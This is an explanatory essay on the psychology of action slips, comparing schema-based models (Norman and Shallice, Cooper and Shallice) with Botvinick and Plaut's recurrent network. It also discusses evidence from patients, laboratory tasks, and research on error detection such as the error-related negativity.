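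Norman and Shallice think the supervisory system may depend on the brain's prefrontal regions, and they find some support for the two levels in patients with frontal lobe damage. In one test, patients sort cards by a rule such as colour until the experimenter changes the rule. Frontal patients tend to keep using the old rule even when they are told it is wrong, yet they are also unusually easy to distract. On this theory, both problems follow from losing the supervisory bias. Without it, patients repeat the same action if one schema is much stronger than the rest, and jump from one thing to another if several are about equally strong.

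The theory is so flexible that it is hard to test. Norman and Shallice suggest that the person in the gardening boots may also have wanted to avoid going to work, and that neither this wish nor the sight of the boots would have been enough on its own. They may well be right, but if any wish, object or memory can add some activation, the theory can explain almost any slip after the event. It can't rule anything out without values for how much activation each influence adds.

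### The fish store in numbers

An invented example shows how such amounts would work. None of the numbers comes from a measurement or a published model.

Suppose that two schemas are competing as the exit comes into view, one for staying on the usual road and one for taking the exit. The driver's habit gives the usual-road schema an activation of 0.70. The sight of the exit gives the exit schema 0.30. Whenever he thinks about the fish, the supervisory system adds another 0.60 to the exit schema, but this bias halves with every ten minutes he spends thinking about something else. After *t* minutes, the activation of the exit schema is therefore

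0.30 + 0.60 × (½)^(*t*/10).

The more active schema wins, provided that it is above a threshold of 0.60.

| Minutes since he thought of the fish | Supervisory bias | Exit schema | Usual-road schema | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Takes the exit |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.70 | Takes the exit |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.70 | Drives home |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.70 | Drives home |

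The home route starts to override the exit schema after just under six minutes. At eight minutes the exit schema is still above the threshold, so he would have taken the exit without a competing habit. After ten minutes the exit schema falls below the threshold, and he would miss the exit even on a road he had never driven. The slip looks the same at eight minutes and at fifteen, but the habit is needed to explain it only at eight minutes.

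Small changes in timing or habit strength can determine whether the driver takes the exit. If a passenger mentions dinner three minutes before the exit, the exit schema stands at 0.79 when they reach it, and the driver turns off. With a slightly weaker habit of 0.65, he could be distracted for nearly eight minutes and still make the turn. At five minutes the exit schema is ahead by only 0.02, so slight random variation could send the same driver to the store one day and home another.

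His intention is the same in every row of the table. Only the activation of the exit schema changes.

### A program that makes coffee

Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, turned the two-level theory into a computer program. Until then it had existed only in words, and they argued that nobody could test it properly in that form. Their program uses 22 schemas to simulate someone making instant coffee from a hospital breakfast tray of 13 objects.

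They also wanted to answer an objection by the psychologist Myrna Schwartz and her colleagues. Norman and Shallice had blamed slips on a loss of supervision, but people often slip in routine tasks, which contention scheduling is supposed to handle without supervision. The objection doesn't apply to the fish-store driver, who needs the extra bias to depart from his routine, but it does apply to someone who makes tea every morning and one day pours the water into a pot with no tea in it. Schwartz and her colleagues suggested that control can also weaken within the routine system, between a higher schema and the lower ones that serve it. The program can be used to test this suggestion.

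Each schema has an activation between 0 and 1, which the program updates on every cycle. The change depends on the net influence on the schema, which is a weighted sum with some noise added:

net influence = *w*₁ × top-down + *w*₂ × environment + *w*₃ × self + *w*₄ × lateral + noise

- Top-down influence comes from the schema one level up, once that schema has gained control. For example, the schema for adding sugar from a bowl excites the schema for picking something up. The excitation is greater when the higher schema is more active, and smaller when that schema has more subgoals to support. It reaches only schemas whose goals are still to be achieved and whose preconditions are in place.
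- Environmental influence depends on how well the situation fits the schema's trigger conditions. A free hand and a small object within reach excite the schema for picking up.
- Self influence is proportional to the schema's own activation, and it helps a leading schema to stay in front. Once the schema has achieved all its subgoals, self influence becomes inhibitory and helps to switch the schema off.
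- Lateral influence is normally inhibition from competitors, meaning schemas that achieve the same goal or share a subgoal. Each competitor contributes in proportion to how far its activation is above its resting level.
- Noise is a small random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.001, which breaks ties and makes one run differ from the next.

Activation also carries over from cycle to cycle. If nothing influences a schema, its activation drifts back to a resting level of 0.10. A schema gains control when its activation passes 0.60.

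The program has to choose objects as well as actions. Each object has a separate activation for each role it could play, such as the source of an ingredient, the target to pour it into, or the implement to use. When the pouring schema gains control, the program fills each role that pouring requires with the most active suitable object. Schemas and the objects they use excite each other.

With suitable settings, the program makes coffee without errors. In one typical run it added coffee, sugar and milk in 12 actions over 397 cycles. In other runs the noise led it to add the milk before the sugar, or to take the sugar from a packet instead of the bowl.

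Cooper and Shallice produced slips by changing the program's settings, assuming that stress, tiredness and distraction have a similar effect in people. When they reduced the top-down and environmental influences, the program made an omission error: it picked up the milk carton, opened it and put it down without pouring. When self influence was too strong, schemas failed to switch off in time, so the program added sugar from the bowl, added more from a packet, and then picked up the same packet and poured again. When they increased the noise and weakened the excitation that objects receive from schemas, the program emptied the cereal bowl into the coffee mug.

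These runs show that the theory can produce the right kinds of error, but it is harder to establish whether it produces them in the right proportions. Cooper and Shallice varied the balance between top-down and environmental influence in 101 steps, with 50 runs at each, and compared the results with patients who have trouble organising everyday actions. One patient, HH, had frontal-lobe damage, and Schwartz's group had filmed him at breakfast 28 times.

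The program made no errors when the balance was between 0.75 and 0.95, where higher values mean more top-down influence. Somewhat below that range it left out steps and repeated actions, much as patients do, and below 0.35 it did little except pick up an object and put it down. But HH also often used the wrong objects. He put oatmeal into his coffee mug nine times, although he could recognise objects perfectly well. The program almost never used the wrong object when only the balance changed. Cooper and Shallice suggest that HH may have had a second deficit, in how schemas activate representations of objects. That is possible, but every extra deficit makes the theory easier to fit to a patient, so the fit is less impressive.

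The simulations also revealed a difficulty in studying slips by observation. Cooper and Shallice scored the same runs with two coding schemes based on published ones. For balances between 0.65 and 0.75, the behaviour looked normal under one scheme, while the other recorded a missing subtask and several steps out of sequence. Researchers watching a person can't inspect internal states, but those of the program showed that a single fault was responsible. The program had picked up the sugar packet instead of the milk carton and then carried on as if the packet were the carton.

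Later work has put more weight on noise. *The simulation of action disorganisation in complex activities of daily living* (Cooper, Schwartz and colleagues, 2005) used a model of action selection to explore three hypotheses about why patients' actions become disorganised. One was that top-down excitation weakens while triggering from below strengthens. *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction and neurophysiological markers* (Caso and Cooper, 2020) reports that researchers later reproduced the patients' errors, both qualitatively and quantitatively, by adding noise to the schema network. If so, the errors may occur because the whole network has become less reliable, and not only because the higher schemas have lost control over the lower ones.

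The original program has two limitations that matter for ordinary slips. It marks each subgoal as done once it is completed, so it cannot add sugar, then milk, and then sugar again, as an absent-minded person might. It also has no way for repetition to strengthen a schema, but in a capture error such as the driver's, the habit is strong because he has driven home that way hundreds of times.

### Two jobs for attention

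In the theories discussed so far, attention matters mainly because it changes how active a schema is. Mylopoulos thinks attention plays two roles in carrying out an intention, and that people make different slips depending on which one fails.

Selective attention picks out the object to act on, which supplies details the schema leaves open, such as how far to reach. The intention helps by keeping a short-term description of the right object in mind. But a bright colour, a similar shape or an association with past rewards can draw attention to something else. If the milk and the orange juice stand side by side in similar cartons, a person who wants milk may activate the correct schema for pouring but apply it to the juice.

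The other job is to keep the right schema active until the task is done, which Mylopoulos attributes to sustained attention. When it fails, a person can lose her place in the sequence. She might skip a step and leave a shop without her change, or repeat one and take her morning vitamin twice. A different schema can also take over. For example, someone goes to the kitchen sink to wash a dish, gets lost in thought and washes his hands instead. Both tasks happen at the sink and begin with turning on the tap, and he has probably washed his hands there far more often.

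The coffee program supports part of this division, since its clearest case of using the wrong object came from a weakened link between schemas and objects. Norman explains some very similar slips differently. When someone poured orange juice into a coffee cup instead of the glass next to it, he attributed the slip to a description too loose to distinguish the cup from the glass. For Mylopoulos, the person can have a specific intention and still attend to the wrong thing. These explanations would be hard to tell apart from a diary entry, because the writer would have to remember exactly what she had in mind before she poured.

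The driver's error is the same kind as the hand-washing error, and his attention could have failed in at least two ways. He may have failed to suppress the old habit, or he may have failed to keep the new task in mind. Mylopoulos accepts that both matter but thinks the second explains more, and cites a 1999 experiment by Tom Manly and colleagues. Participants saw digits from 1 to 9 and had to press a key as quickly as possible for every digit except 3. This is one of the few laboratory tasks that reliably produce slips, because people get used to pressing and then press for the 3 as well.

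In the standard version, people who reported many slips in everyday life did worse than people who reported few. The researchers then made the task less demanding on sustained attention, for instance by shortening the intervals between the 3s. Participants still had to stop themselves from pressing, but the two groups no longer differed in performance. Mylopoulos concludes that the groups differ mainly in how well they sustain attention.

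The experiment measures attention separately from the everyday slips that attention is meant to explain. Without such a measure, "his attention lapsed" might only be another way of saying that he slipped. But besides reducing the need for sustained attention, the change to the task may have weakened the habit of pressing and made it easier to hold back, because participants make fewer presses in a row if the 3s come closer together. The result therefore does not clearly separate the two explanations.

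The timing of a lapse in attention may also matter. In *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task*, Botvinick and Bylsma repeatedly interrupted people making coffee and found that slips were more likely after an interruption near the middle of a subtask than after one at its end. Norman and Shallice hold that people need attention mainly when they start or stop an action, which suggests that interruptions should instead do most harm between subtasks. A rival model without separate schemas had predicted the observed pattern.

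## Do slips show that action plans are stored as separate units?

Cooper and Shallice hand-coded the coffee program with one unit for adding sugar, another for adding milk, and a higher-level one for making the drink. Some of the program's slips occur because it selects the wrong unit. People make similar slips, but this would show that they also store their plans as separate units only if a system without such units could not slip in the same way.

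To test whether action plans are stored as separate units, Botvinick and Plaut (2004, *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*) trained a neural network to make coffee and tea. The network learned from examples, without a built-in unit for any subtask.

The case for schemas goes back to 1951, when the psychologist Karl Lashley argued against the idea that a sequence of actions is a chain in which each action triggers the next. Someone who has just stirred her coffee may need to add cream, add sugar or drink it, and the stirring alone doesn't determine which. Lashley concluded that she also needs a representation of the whole sequence.

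Botvinick and Plaut agree that a person needs to keep track of where she is in a task, but they doubt that this requires a hierarchy of schemas. They give the example of a waiter with three regular customers, one who takes no sugar, one who takes one scoop and one who takes two. If the waiter has a single schema for adding sugar, it's unclear how the amount can vary with the customer. If he has a separate schema for each amount, the theory leaves out how much the routines have in common. A schema could have a slot for the number of scoops, but then the theorist has to decide which tasks are similar enough to share a schema. Spreading jelly and spreading peanut butter presumably share one, but it's less clear whether waxing a car does too.

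### A network that makes coffee

The network consists of simple units in three layers. The input layer describes the object the simulated agent is looking at and the object it is holding, using features such as "cup", "one handle" and "brown liquid". The output layer has a unit for each action, including shifts of gaze such as looking at the spoon. The agent acts on the object it is looking at, using the object it is holding as the tool. For example, if it is looking at the cup and holding an open packet of sugar, pouring puts sugar in the cup. The simulation then updates the scene, which becomes the next input.

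Between these layers are 50 hidden units. Each receives activation from the input layer and from the hidden layer as it was one step earlier. The activation of unit *j* is

*a*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ)),

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of a unit that feeds into it and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The sum runs over all such units, and the formula turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

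The connections from the previous step make the network recurrent, which lets it retain information that is no longer in the scene. In the simulation, coffee with sugar looks exactly like coffee without it, so only the hidden layer can record whether sugar has been added.

Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions of the coffee routine, with sugar before or after cream and from a packet or a bowl, and on two versions of the tea routine. The coffee routine they print in full takes 37 steps, including shifts of gaze. The training set also contained 267 single-step examples of what someone could do in a given situation, which taught the network, for instance, that putting something down requires holding it. At each step, a learning procedure adjusted the network's connections to bring its output closer to the correct action. The network went through the training set 20,000 times.

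Half of the training runs included an instruction to make coffee or tea, present only at the first step, and the rest had no instruction. After training, the network made no errors in 300 test runs.

No unit in this network stands for adding sugar. The same hidden units and connections serve both drinks and all their subtasks. Botvinick and Plaut say that the idea of a schema may be useful for describing what the network does over time, but that the network itself contains no schemas.

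The network does represent context, however. When it adds sugar from a packet, it receives the same inputs and performs the same actions whether it is making coffee or tea, but the pattern of activation across its hidden layer differs slightly between the two. This difference matters after the last stir, when the network should put down the spoon if it is making tea and look for the cream if it is making coffee. Botvinick and Plaut kept the input fixed at this point and gradually changed the hidden pattern from the tea version to the coffee version. The unit for putting down the spoon became less active, and the unit for looking at the cream carton became more active until it overtook the spoon unit.

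So the hidden pattern carries information about which drink the network is making, and changing the pattern changes what the network does. On a representational theory, such a pattern can count as an internal state with content, even though no separate part of the network means "make tea".

After training on all three orders from the waiter's customers, the network also made each one correctly. Its hidden patterns were very similar wherever the routines overlapped.

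### How noise produces slips

To simulate distraction, Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the hidden units after each action. With only a little noise, most errors occurred between subtasks, as human slips tend to. The network usually performed a whole subtask correctly but at the wrong time. It repeated subtasks, left them out, or performed ones from the other drink. Its most common error when making tea was to add cream, which it had previously done only with coffee.

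Sometimes the network added sugar, then cream, and then sugar again. When it finishes with the cream, its hidden pattern should be the one for coffee that already has sugar. If noise has pushed the pattern closer to the one for coffee without sugar, the network looks for the sugar. In these runs the pattern usually began to drift several steps earlier, while the network was still adding cream. The drift had no visible effect then because the steps for adding cream are the same with or without sugar.

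The fish-store driver may have slipped in a similar way. While both routes follow the same road, he can lose track of where he is going without driving any differently, and the loss shows only at the exit. The fading bias in the earlier worked example has the same consequence, so this pattern does not distinguish the network from a schema theory.

The network works better as an explanation of why habits intrude. Botvinick and Plaut retrained it with different proportions of coffee-making and tea-making, then measured how often it added cream to tea.

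| Training | Odds of adding cream to tea |
|---|---|
| Five times as much tea as coffee | 0.02 |
| Equal amounts | 0.07 |
| Five times as much coffee as tea | 0.15 |

The more training the network had in making coffee, the less noise it took to make it switch from making tea to making coffee. This pattern is expected of capture errors, and the coffee program could not reproduce it. Noise in the network's hidden layer also produced both omissions and repetitions, whereas the coffee program needed separate changes to its settings to produce them.

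However, the network was trained to make only two drinks, so a lapse from one routine could lead only to the other. People know thousands of routines, and the simulation doesn't explain why a particular one intrudes.

### Interrupting people who make coffee

The network also predicts that distraction does most harm in the middle of a subtask. While it adds cream, its patterns for coffee with and without sugar become more alike towards the middle and then separate again, because training keeps them apart mainly where the next action depends on the difference.

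Suppose, to simplify, that a single hidden unit carries this information. At the start and end of the subtask its activation is 0.80 if the sugar is in and 0.20 if it isn't, but in the middle the values are 0.55 and 0.45. A disturbance of 0.10 would do little harm at either end. In the middle it could turn one value into the other. (These numbers are invented, and in the real network the difference involves many units.)

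Distraction in the middle of a subtask should therefore cause more slips at the next transition than distraction just before that transition. Botvinick and Plaut added a burst of noise at a single step and found many errors when it came in the middle of the cream subtask, but none when it came at the end.

To test the prediction, Botvinick and Bylsma had 22 students each make 50 cups of instant coffee in a session of about an hour. Four of those who slipped came back for a second session, for a total of 26 sessions. The students added the coffee first, then cream and sugar in an order they varied from cup to cup, and stirred after each ingredient.

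On 80% of the cups, the experimenter called "Freeze!" The student put everything down, worked out a subtraction problem about money, and then went back to the coffee. Half of the planned interruptions came in the middle of the subtask, just after the student had poured in the cream or sugar, and the other half came just after the student had stirred it in.

The student made an error by reaching for an ingredient that was already in the cup, or by reaching for the cup to hand it over while an ingredient was missing. These reaches counted as errors even if the student broke them off.

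| Interruption | Cups with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Middle of a subtask | 19 | 4.0% |
| End of a subtask | 4 | 0.9% |

Errors occurred in 13 of the 26 sessions, and in 11 of these the rate was higher after interruptions in the middle. Some students also forgot to stir after an interruption, or stirred twice, which might have led to further errors. But the difference remained, at ten errors against one, when the researchers left out the cups with stirring errors.

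This is good evidence for the network, because the prediction came before the experiment and conflicts with the view that people need attention mainly between subtasks. The coffee program makes no clear prediction. Noise could corrupt its record of finished subgoals, but that would not explain why the middle of a subtask is the most vulnerable point.

The result still rests on only 23 errors in one task, and Botvinick and Bylsma call for replications. A schema theorist could also explain it differently. A student interrupted after stirring has to decide what to do next as soon as she returns, so she may stop and think. A student interrupted after pouring only has to stir, and by the time she reaches the choice she may be acting automatically again. On this explanation, the interruption at the end causes fewer slips because it prompts the student to pay attention, and the experiment does not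 rule this out. A distraction that didn't require people to stop and restart would be a better test.

### Patients and damaged networks

Brain damage can leave people unable to organise everyday tasks, a condition called action disorganisation syndrome. Botvinick and Plaut treat it as a severe form of what happens in ordinary slips, and simulated it by adding more noise to their model.

Schwartz's group measured how fragmented patients' behaviour was by counting actions outside any completed subtask. About a month after his problems began, roughly half of HH's actions at breakfast were of this kind, and the share fell over the following weeks. In the network, the share rose smoothly from 1% at a noise variance of 0.10 to 11% at 0.30 and 58% at 0.50. By contrast, gradually weakening top-down control in the coffee program produced abrupt changes in behaviour.

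The network also reproduced a pattern that the coffee program had missed. Among patients with head injuries, those who make more errors also have a larger proportion of omissions. In the network this happens partly because a fragmented sequence rarely reaches its goal. Strong noise also favours actions that fit many situations, such as picking things up and putting them down, over more specific ones such as tearing open a packet. Severely affected patients seem to spend a lot of time toying with objects, but when Botvinick and Plaut wrote, nobody had formally tested whether these patients favour general actions.

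The network matches the proportions of patients' errors less well. At a noise variance of 0.20, omissions made up 77% of its errors, compared with about 30–40% across studies of patients. The most severely impaired patients also make mostly omissions, so this gap depends partly on which patients and which noise level are compared. But in one of Schwartz's studies, about a third of patients' errors involved using the wrong object, adding irrelevant actions, leaving out a tool or using the wrong amount, compared with only 8% of the network's errors. The coffee program also had trouble with wrong objects, so neither model has a clear advantage here.

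Some patients don't seem to fit on a single scale from mild to severe. In *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks*, Niki, Kumada and colleagues (2019) describe people with damage only to the right frontal lobe. These patients rarely left out steps or did them in the wrong order, but they often used objects that the task did not require. One patient, who had to wrap a gift at a table that also held calligraphy tools, first wrote a list of gifts in calligraphy and then wrapped the gift. None of the healthy participants did this.

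Niki and colleagues suggest that these patients still know how the steps go but have trouble planning which steps the situation calls for. If they are right, knowing a routine and fitting it to the occasion depend on partly separate processes, which fits the two-level theory better than a single network with varying amounts of noise. However, their article is an opinion piece, and most of the other patients they discuss had damage in several regions. Errors of order and omission, for example, have followed damage to the frontal, temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. Such cases are weak evidence that the brain keeps its schemas in one place and its supervisor in another.

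Even if we knew exactly where the damage was, the errors might not reveal what kind it was. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, damaged the coffee-and-tea network by cutting connections, adding noise to connection strengths, removing units, adding noise to activations, and scaling down all the connection strengths by the same factor. All but the last had equivalent effects on behaviour.

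This helps Botvinick and Plaut because it shows that their results don't depend on adding noise to the activations. But it also means that very different faults in one network can produce the same errors, so it's hard to infer the fault from the errors. It's even harder to infer which kind of system produced them. Caso and Cooper report that adding noise to a network of schemas also reproduces patients' errors, so we can't use these errors to determine whether a patient's brain contains schemas.

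### Habits in the laboratory

Laboratory tasks can examine how habits intrude more directly than diaries can, because the experimenter controls both the practice and the instructions.

In the slips-of-action task, participants first learn which key to press for each of several pictures to obtain a particular outcome. The experimenter then tells them that some outcomes are now worthless and shows the pictures in quick succession. Participants should respond only when the outcome still has value, and pressing for a worthless one counts as a slip. As in the driver's situation, a familiar cue prompts a response that no longer serves the person's goal. But a participant may also press because she has forgotten which outcome goes with the picture. That is a planning mistake, and the score alone can't distinguish it from a true slip.

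In a 2019 study, Hardwick and colleagues had participants practise responses to a set of symbols and then learn new responses to some of them. Participants could give the new responses when they had enough time, but they reverted to the old habit when forced to respond very quickly. They had clearly learned the new responses, so they weren't making these errors simply because they didn't know the correct ones. The brain had apparently prepared the practised response first and, given time, replaced it with the correct one.

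The Slip Induction Task in Clark's (2010) *‘Oops! I can’t believe I did that!!’* used a longer routine. People learned a sequence of movements, and on occasional later trials the cues unexpectedly changed. Older adults slipped less often than younger ones but took longer, apparently trading speed for accuracy. This fits the idea that extra time helps people override a habit, though age groups differ in many other ways. Clark then tested whether young adults would also slip less if they slowed down.

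These experiments show that old know-how survives after a person learns to do something else, and that it can guide action before her current goal does. They don't show how the brain stores it. An old schema might become active faster than a new one, or a single network's connections might still reflect years of practice, biasing it towards the old response until information about the current task has had time to influence it.

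### The argument about flexible goals

In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) compared the network with their own model and defended the traditional view that schemas and goals help cause behaviour. They objected that the network depended too heavily on the sequences in its training, did not make the right kinds of error, and could not explain how people pursue goals flexibly.

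Flexible goals are the hardest of these for the network. Someone who runs out of milk can use cream, drink her coffee black, or go to the shop and finish later. She doesn't need to rehearse each variation thousands of times. If she represents the goal separately from the steps, she can keep the goal and change the steps. In the network, the goal and the steps are mixed in one pattern, which the network learned by copying complete routines.

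Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that their critics had mistaken superficial matters of implementation for fundamental theoretical ones. A shortcoming of one simulation need not be a shortcoming of every network without schemas. For example, Botvinick and Plaut's network was trained with 20,000 passes through the training set, but they had already reported that about half as many were enough, and that a network with relevant background knowledge can learn a new task faster.

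The reply is less convincing about goals, since more or better examples might not give the network any. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also criticises the network for its implausible training and its failure to account for goal-directed behaviour, but it proposes to solve both problems with another kind of network. This one uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns from rewards instead of being told the correct action at every step. If this works, Botvinick and Plaut's network lacks goals because of how they trained it, not because it lacks schemas.

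*A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine procedure when circumstances changed. Their actions did not depend only on which steps had usually gone together. This is some evidence against the theory that people only reproduce the statistics of their past behaviour, though a network could also respond to other influences, such as rewards or instructions.

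The driver's case shows why the disagreement matters. He has driven home hundreds of times, and a network like Botvinick and Plaut's could have learned the route gradually. But he decided to buy fish at lunchtime, and that decision was supposed to change his route the same evening. Slow changes to connection strengths can't explain how he stored it. Botvinick and Plaut don't claim that they can. Their simulations model how routines consolidate gradually and include no mechanism for learning something in one go.

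He therefore needs a way to store a new plan quickly and keep it available for hours while he does other things. He can also report the plan, put it off until tomorrow, or decide to stop at the bank first. The simplest explanation is that he stores the plan at least partly separately from the routines that carry it out, but this argument rests on what he can do when nothing goes wrong. His slip is evidence only that something in him had to keep track of where he was going, and that it failed to steer him at the exit. A separate schema could keep track of his destination, but so could a pattern spread across a whole network.

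## How does an agent notice its own slip?

People catch many of their slips, some almost before they happen. One person in Norman's collection was about to pour tea into an empty tomato can next to the teacup but stopped in time. People notice other slips much later. Someone poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it without noticing anything odd, and saw the mistake only when she wanted coffee and found the remains of the juice.

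Norman argued that if someone starts the wrong action and then stops it, some mechanism must be monitoring her behaviour, and it must be separate from the mechanism that selects and carries out the action. The argument is intuitive. One process had already selected the tomato can, so it seems that a different one must have detected the error.

A process that keeps running can produce a different result a moment later. Someone who misreads "causal" as "casual" may correct herself just by continuing to look, without a separate process checking her reading. So catching a slip early is evidence of a separate monitor only if the process that selected the action could not have corrected the slip itself.

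A better case for Norman comes from Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*. Someone planned to lock a door without putting the chain on, locked it, and went on to put on the chain while thinking that this was not what they wanted to do. Here the knowledge of the error and the wrong movement ran side by side, which is hard to explain if a single process is responsible for both. (It is a borderline slip, because it was inadvertent only at the start.)

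### Predicting the result of a movement

The best-known kind of comparator comes from the study of motor control. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also keeps a copy of the command, called an efference copy. A forward model, which is a learned model of how the body and its surroundings respond to commands, uses this copy to predict what the person will see and feel. The comparator then subtracts the prediction from the feedback:

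prediction error = actual feedback − predicted feedback.

If the difference between the predicted and actual feedback is large, the motor system can adjust the movement. The prediction is useful partly because feedback takes time to arrive. It also helps people tell changes they cause from changes in the world. When someone moves her eyes, the image sweeps across her retinas but the room seems to stay still. If she gently presses the side of one eye, the room seems to jump, because the usual command to the eye muscles is missing and the brain has no copy of it from which to predict the change.

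Suppose the fish-store driver turns the wheel 20 degrees to follow a bend, but the wheel is stiff. A little later he drives past the exit. The comparator would work roughly as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Situation | Command | Predicted turn | Actual turn | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff wheel on a bend | Turn 20° | 20° | 17° | −3° |
| Passing the exit | Hold steady | 0° | 0° | 0° |

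The comparator registers an error on the bend, where the driver is doing what he intends, but none at the exit, where he slips, because the prediction comes from the command, and the command at the exit was already wrong. The comparison can show that his hands moved as commanded, but not that he needed a different command. If anything, the comparison should be least useful for capture errors, because practice makes predictions more accurate and the driver has practised the way home more than any other route.

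*Errors in Imagined and Executed Typing* makes a similar distinction between motor command errors, in which a typist intends the right text but uses the wrong finger or timing, and higher-order planning errors, such as leaving out a word. In earlier experiments, people reported fewer motor command errors when they imagined typing than when they typed, but they reported planning errors equally often. That makes sense if people find many motor errors by comparing a movement with its feedback, since an imagined movement produces no feedback.

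Norman's collection includes an example of a check at the wrong level. A man driving a van saw that the passenger-side mirror was out of position and asked his passenger to adjust the window. The confused passenger asked what he wanted, and the driver repeated the request, again saying "window". They went through several frustrating rounds of this. Norman suggests that whatever monitored the driver's speech was checking whether he pronounced "window" properly, which he did.

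### Checking against the goal

To notice a slip, a person has to compare what she is doing with what she intended. Norman saw that this is difficult because the two must be described at the same level before they can be compared. Suppose a driver intends to drive home, and his right hand moves down while his left hand moves up. Nobody can tell from this alone whether the movements are a good way of carrying out the intention, because the intention specifies only a destination. In speech, the gap between an idea and a sound is so wide that checking one against the other would take the whole process of understanding speech.

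Norman's solution was to have many comparisons, each at a different level. In speech, one might check pitch and loudness, another pronunciation, another the choice of words, and another the meaning. The mirror error would have passed the pronunciation check but failed the word check, if the word check had been working.

This proposal has difficulty explaining how the fish-store driver notices his slip. He is holding the wheel steady, staying in his lane, and following the road that his active schema specifies. His drive is wrong only in relation to his intended destination, so he can notice the error only if some process in him compares the two, and that process must use his intention. But he missed the exit because the intention was not active enough to steer him. If the same lapse also keeps it out of the comparison, a separate monitor won't help unless it has its own access to the intention.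 Otherwise, he would have to wait until something reminded him of the fish.

The orange-juice slip seems to have been of this kind. The woman was holding the mug as she drank and could have seen that it wasn't a glass. She noticed only when a new desire, for coffee, made what was in it matter.

### A brain signal after errors

Everyday slips are too rare and varied for researchers to record brain activity as people notice them, so researchers use simple tasks in which people make many quick errors. In the flanker task, a participant might press a left-hand key if the middle letter of a row is H and a right-hand key if it is S. People respond more slowly and make more errors on SSHSS than on HHHHH, because the outer letters in SSHSS are assigned to the other key.

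These errors resemble slips in some respects. The participants know the rule, intend to follow it and are able to. They often press the wrong key because they respond before they have finished processing the letters. But the task leaves them little time to lose track of what they are doing, and the letters that determine the right answer are in front of them when they choose.

In the early 1990s, research groups led by Michael Falkenstein and William Gehring found that an electrode on the scalp picks up a negative voltage, called the error-related negativity (ERN), when people make such errors. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) reports that the ERN begins around the time of the wrong response, often slightly before it, and peaks roughly 100 milliseconds afterwards. It occurs whether the participant sees or hears the stimulus, and whichever part of the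 body she responds with. It is larger when the instructions stress accuracy over speed, and when she corrects the error quickly. Its most likely source is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. One patient with a rare lesion confined to part of this region had a weaker ERN than healthy participants and corrected fewer errors.

The signal comes too early to depend on feedback from the experimenter, so it is good evidence that the brain can register errors internally, though it does not show how the brain does so.

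The most common explanation of the ERN has been that it reflects a mismatch between the response the participant made and the correct one. After pressing the wrong key, she continues to process the letters and arrives at a representation of the correct response, which a comparator compares with an efference copy of the response she made. Unlike the motor comparator, whose standard is the expected result of the command she gave, this comparator uses the response she should have made. The counterpart of the driver's intention to buy fish would be her intention to follow the instructions, but the standard here is a particular key press, worked out from a letter on the screen.

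### Conflict between responses

Yeung and colleagues explain the same signal without a comparator. They propose that the anterior cingulate responds to conflict, meaning that two incompatible responses are active at once. In their neural network model of the flanker task, each key has a response unit, and the two units inhibit each other. The amount of conflict is

conflict = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ,

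where *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the activations of two response units and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The connection is inhibitory, so *w*ᵢⱼ is negative, and the minus sign at the front makes the result positive. A unit whose activation falls below zero contributes nothing.

Suppose there are only two keys, the left one is correct, and the connection has a strength of −1 in each direction. The sum counts the pair twice, once in each order, so conflict is 2 × *a*(left) × *a*(right). The following values are invented.

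| Trial and moment | Left unit | Right unit | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trial, at the key press | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Correct trial, 100 ms later | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Error trial, at the key press | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Error trial, 100 ms later | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Conflict is the same on both trials when the participant presses the key, because the formula does not depend on which response is correct. Afterwards, on the correct trial, further processing of the letters supports the response she has already made, and the other unit becomes inactive. On the error trial, further processing activates the correct response while the wrong one is still active, so conflict rises. A detector that signals an error whenever conflict is above 0.30 at 100 milliseconds would classify both trials correctly, even though it has no information about what the participant was supposed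 to do.

The last row also shows why Yeung and colleagues doubt the mismatch explanation. The wrong response is still the more active one at that point. If a comparator treated the more active response as the intended one, both the intended and actual responses would be "right key", and it would register no mismatch. Yet in their simulations the signal begins while the wrong response is more active, and electrical recordings from people suggest the same. A defender could say that the comparator gets the correct response from somewhere else. But nobody had built a computer model of the mismatch explanation when Yeung and colleagues wrote, so it was hard to say exactly what it predicted.

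### Is conflict a good enough signal?

Conflict also occurs before many correct responses, so it could be a poor guide to errors. Yeung and colleagues tested this with a version of their model that favoured accuracy over speed and made 90 errors in 1,000 simulated trials. A detector that measured conflict from the moment of the response caught about 68 of the errors but also raised 41 false alarms, because a little conflict remains after correct responses too. When measurement began six processing cycles (about 96 milliseconds) after the response, the detector could catch 95% of the errors, and fewer than 3% of its signals were false alarms.

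People perform at a similar level. In experiments by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt, participants made errors on around 5% of trials and noticed 80–95% of those errors when they had enough time. About 7–9% of the errors they reported were false alarms. This comparison shows that conflict could be enough to detect errors in such tasks. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that people rely on conflict. They were also free to choose the delay and threshold that worked best.

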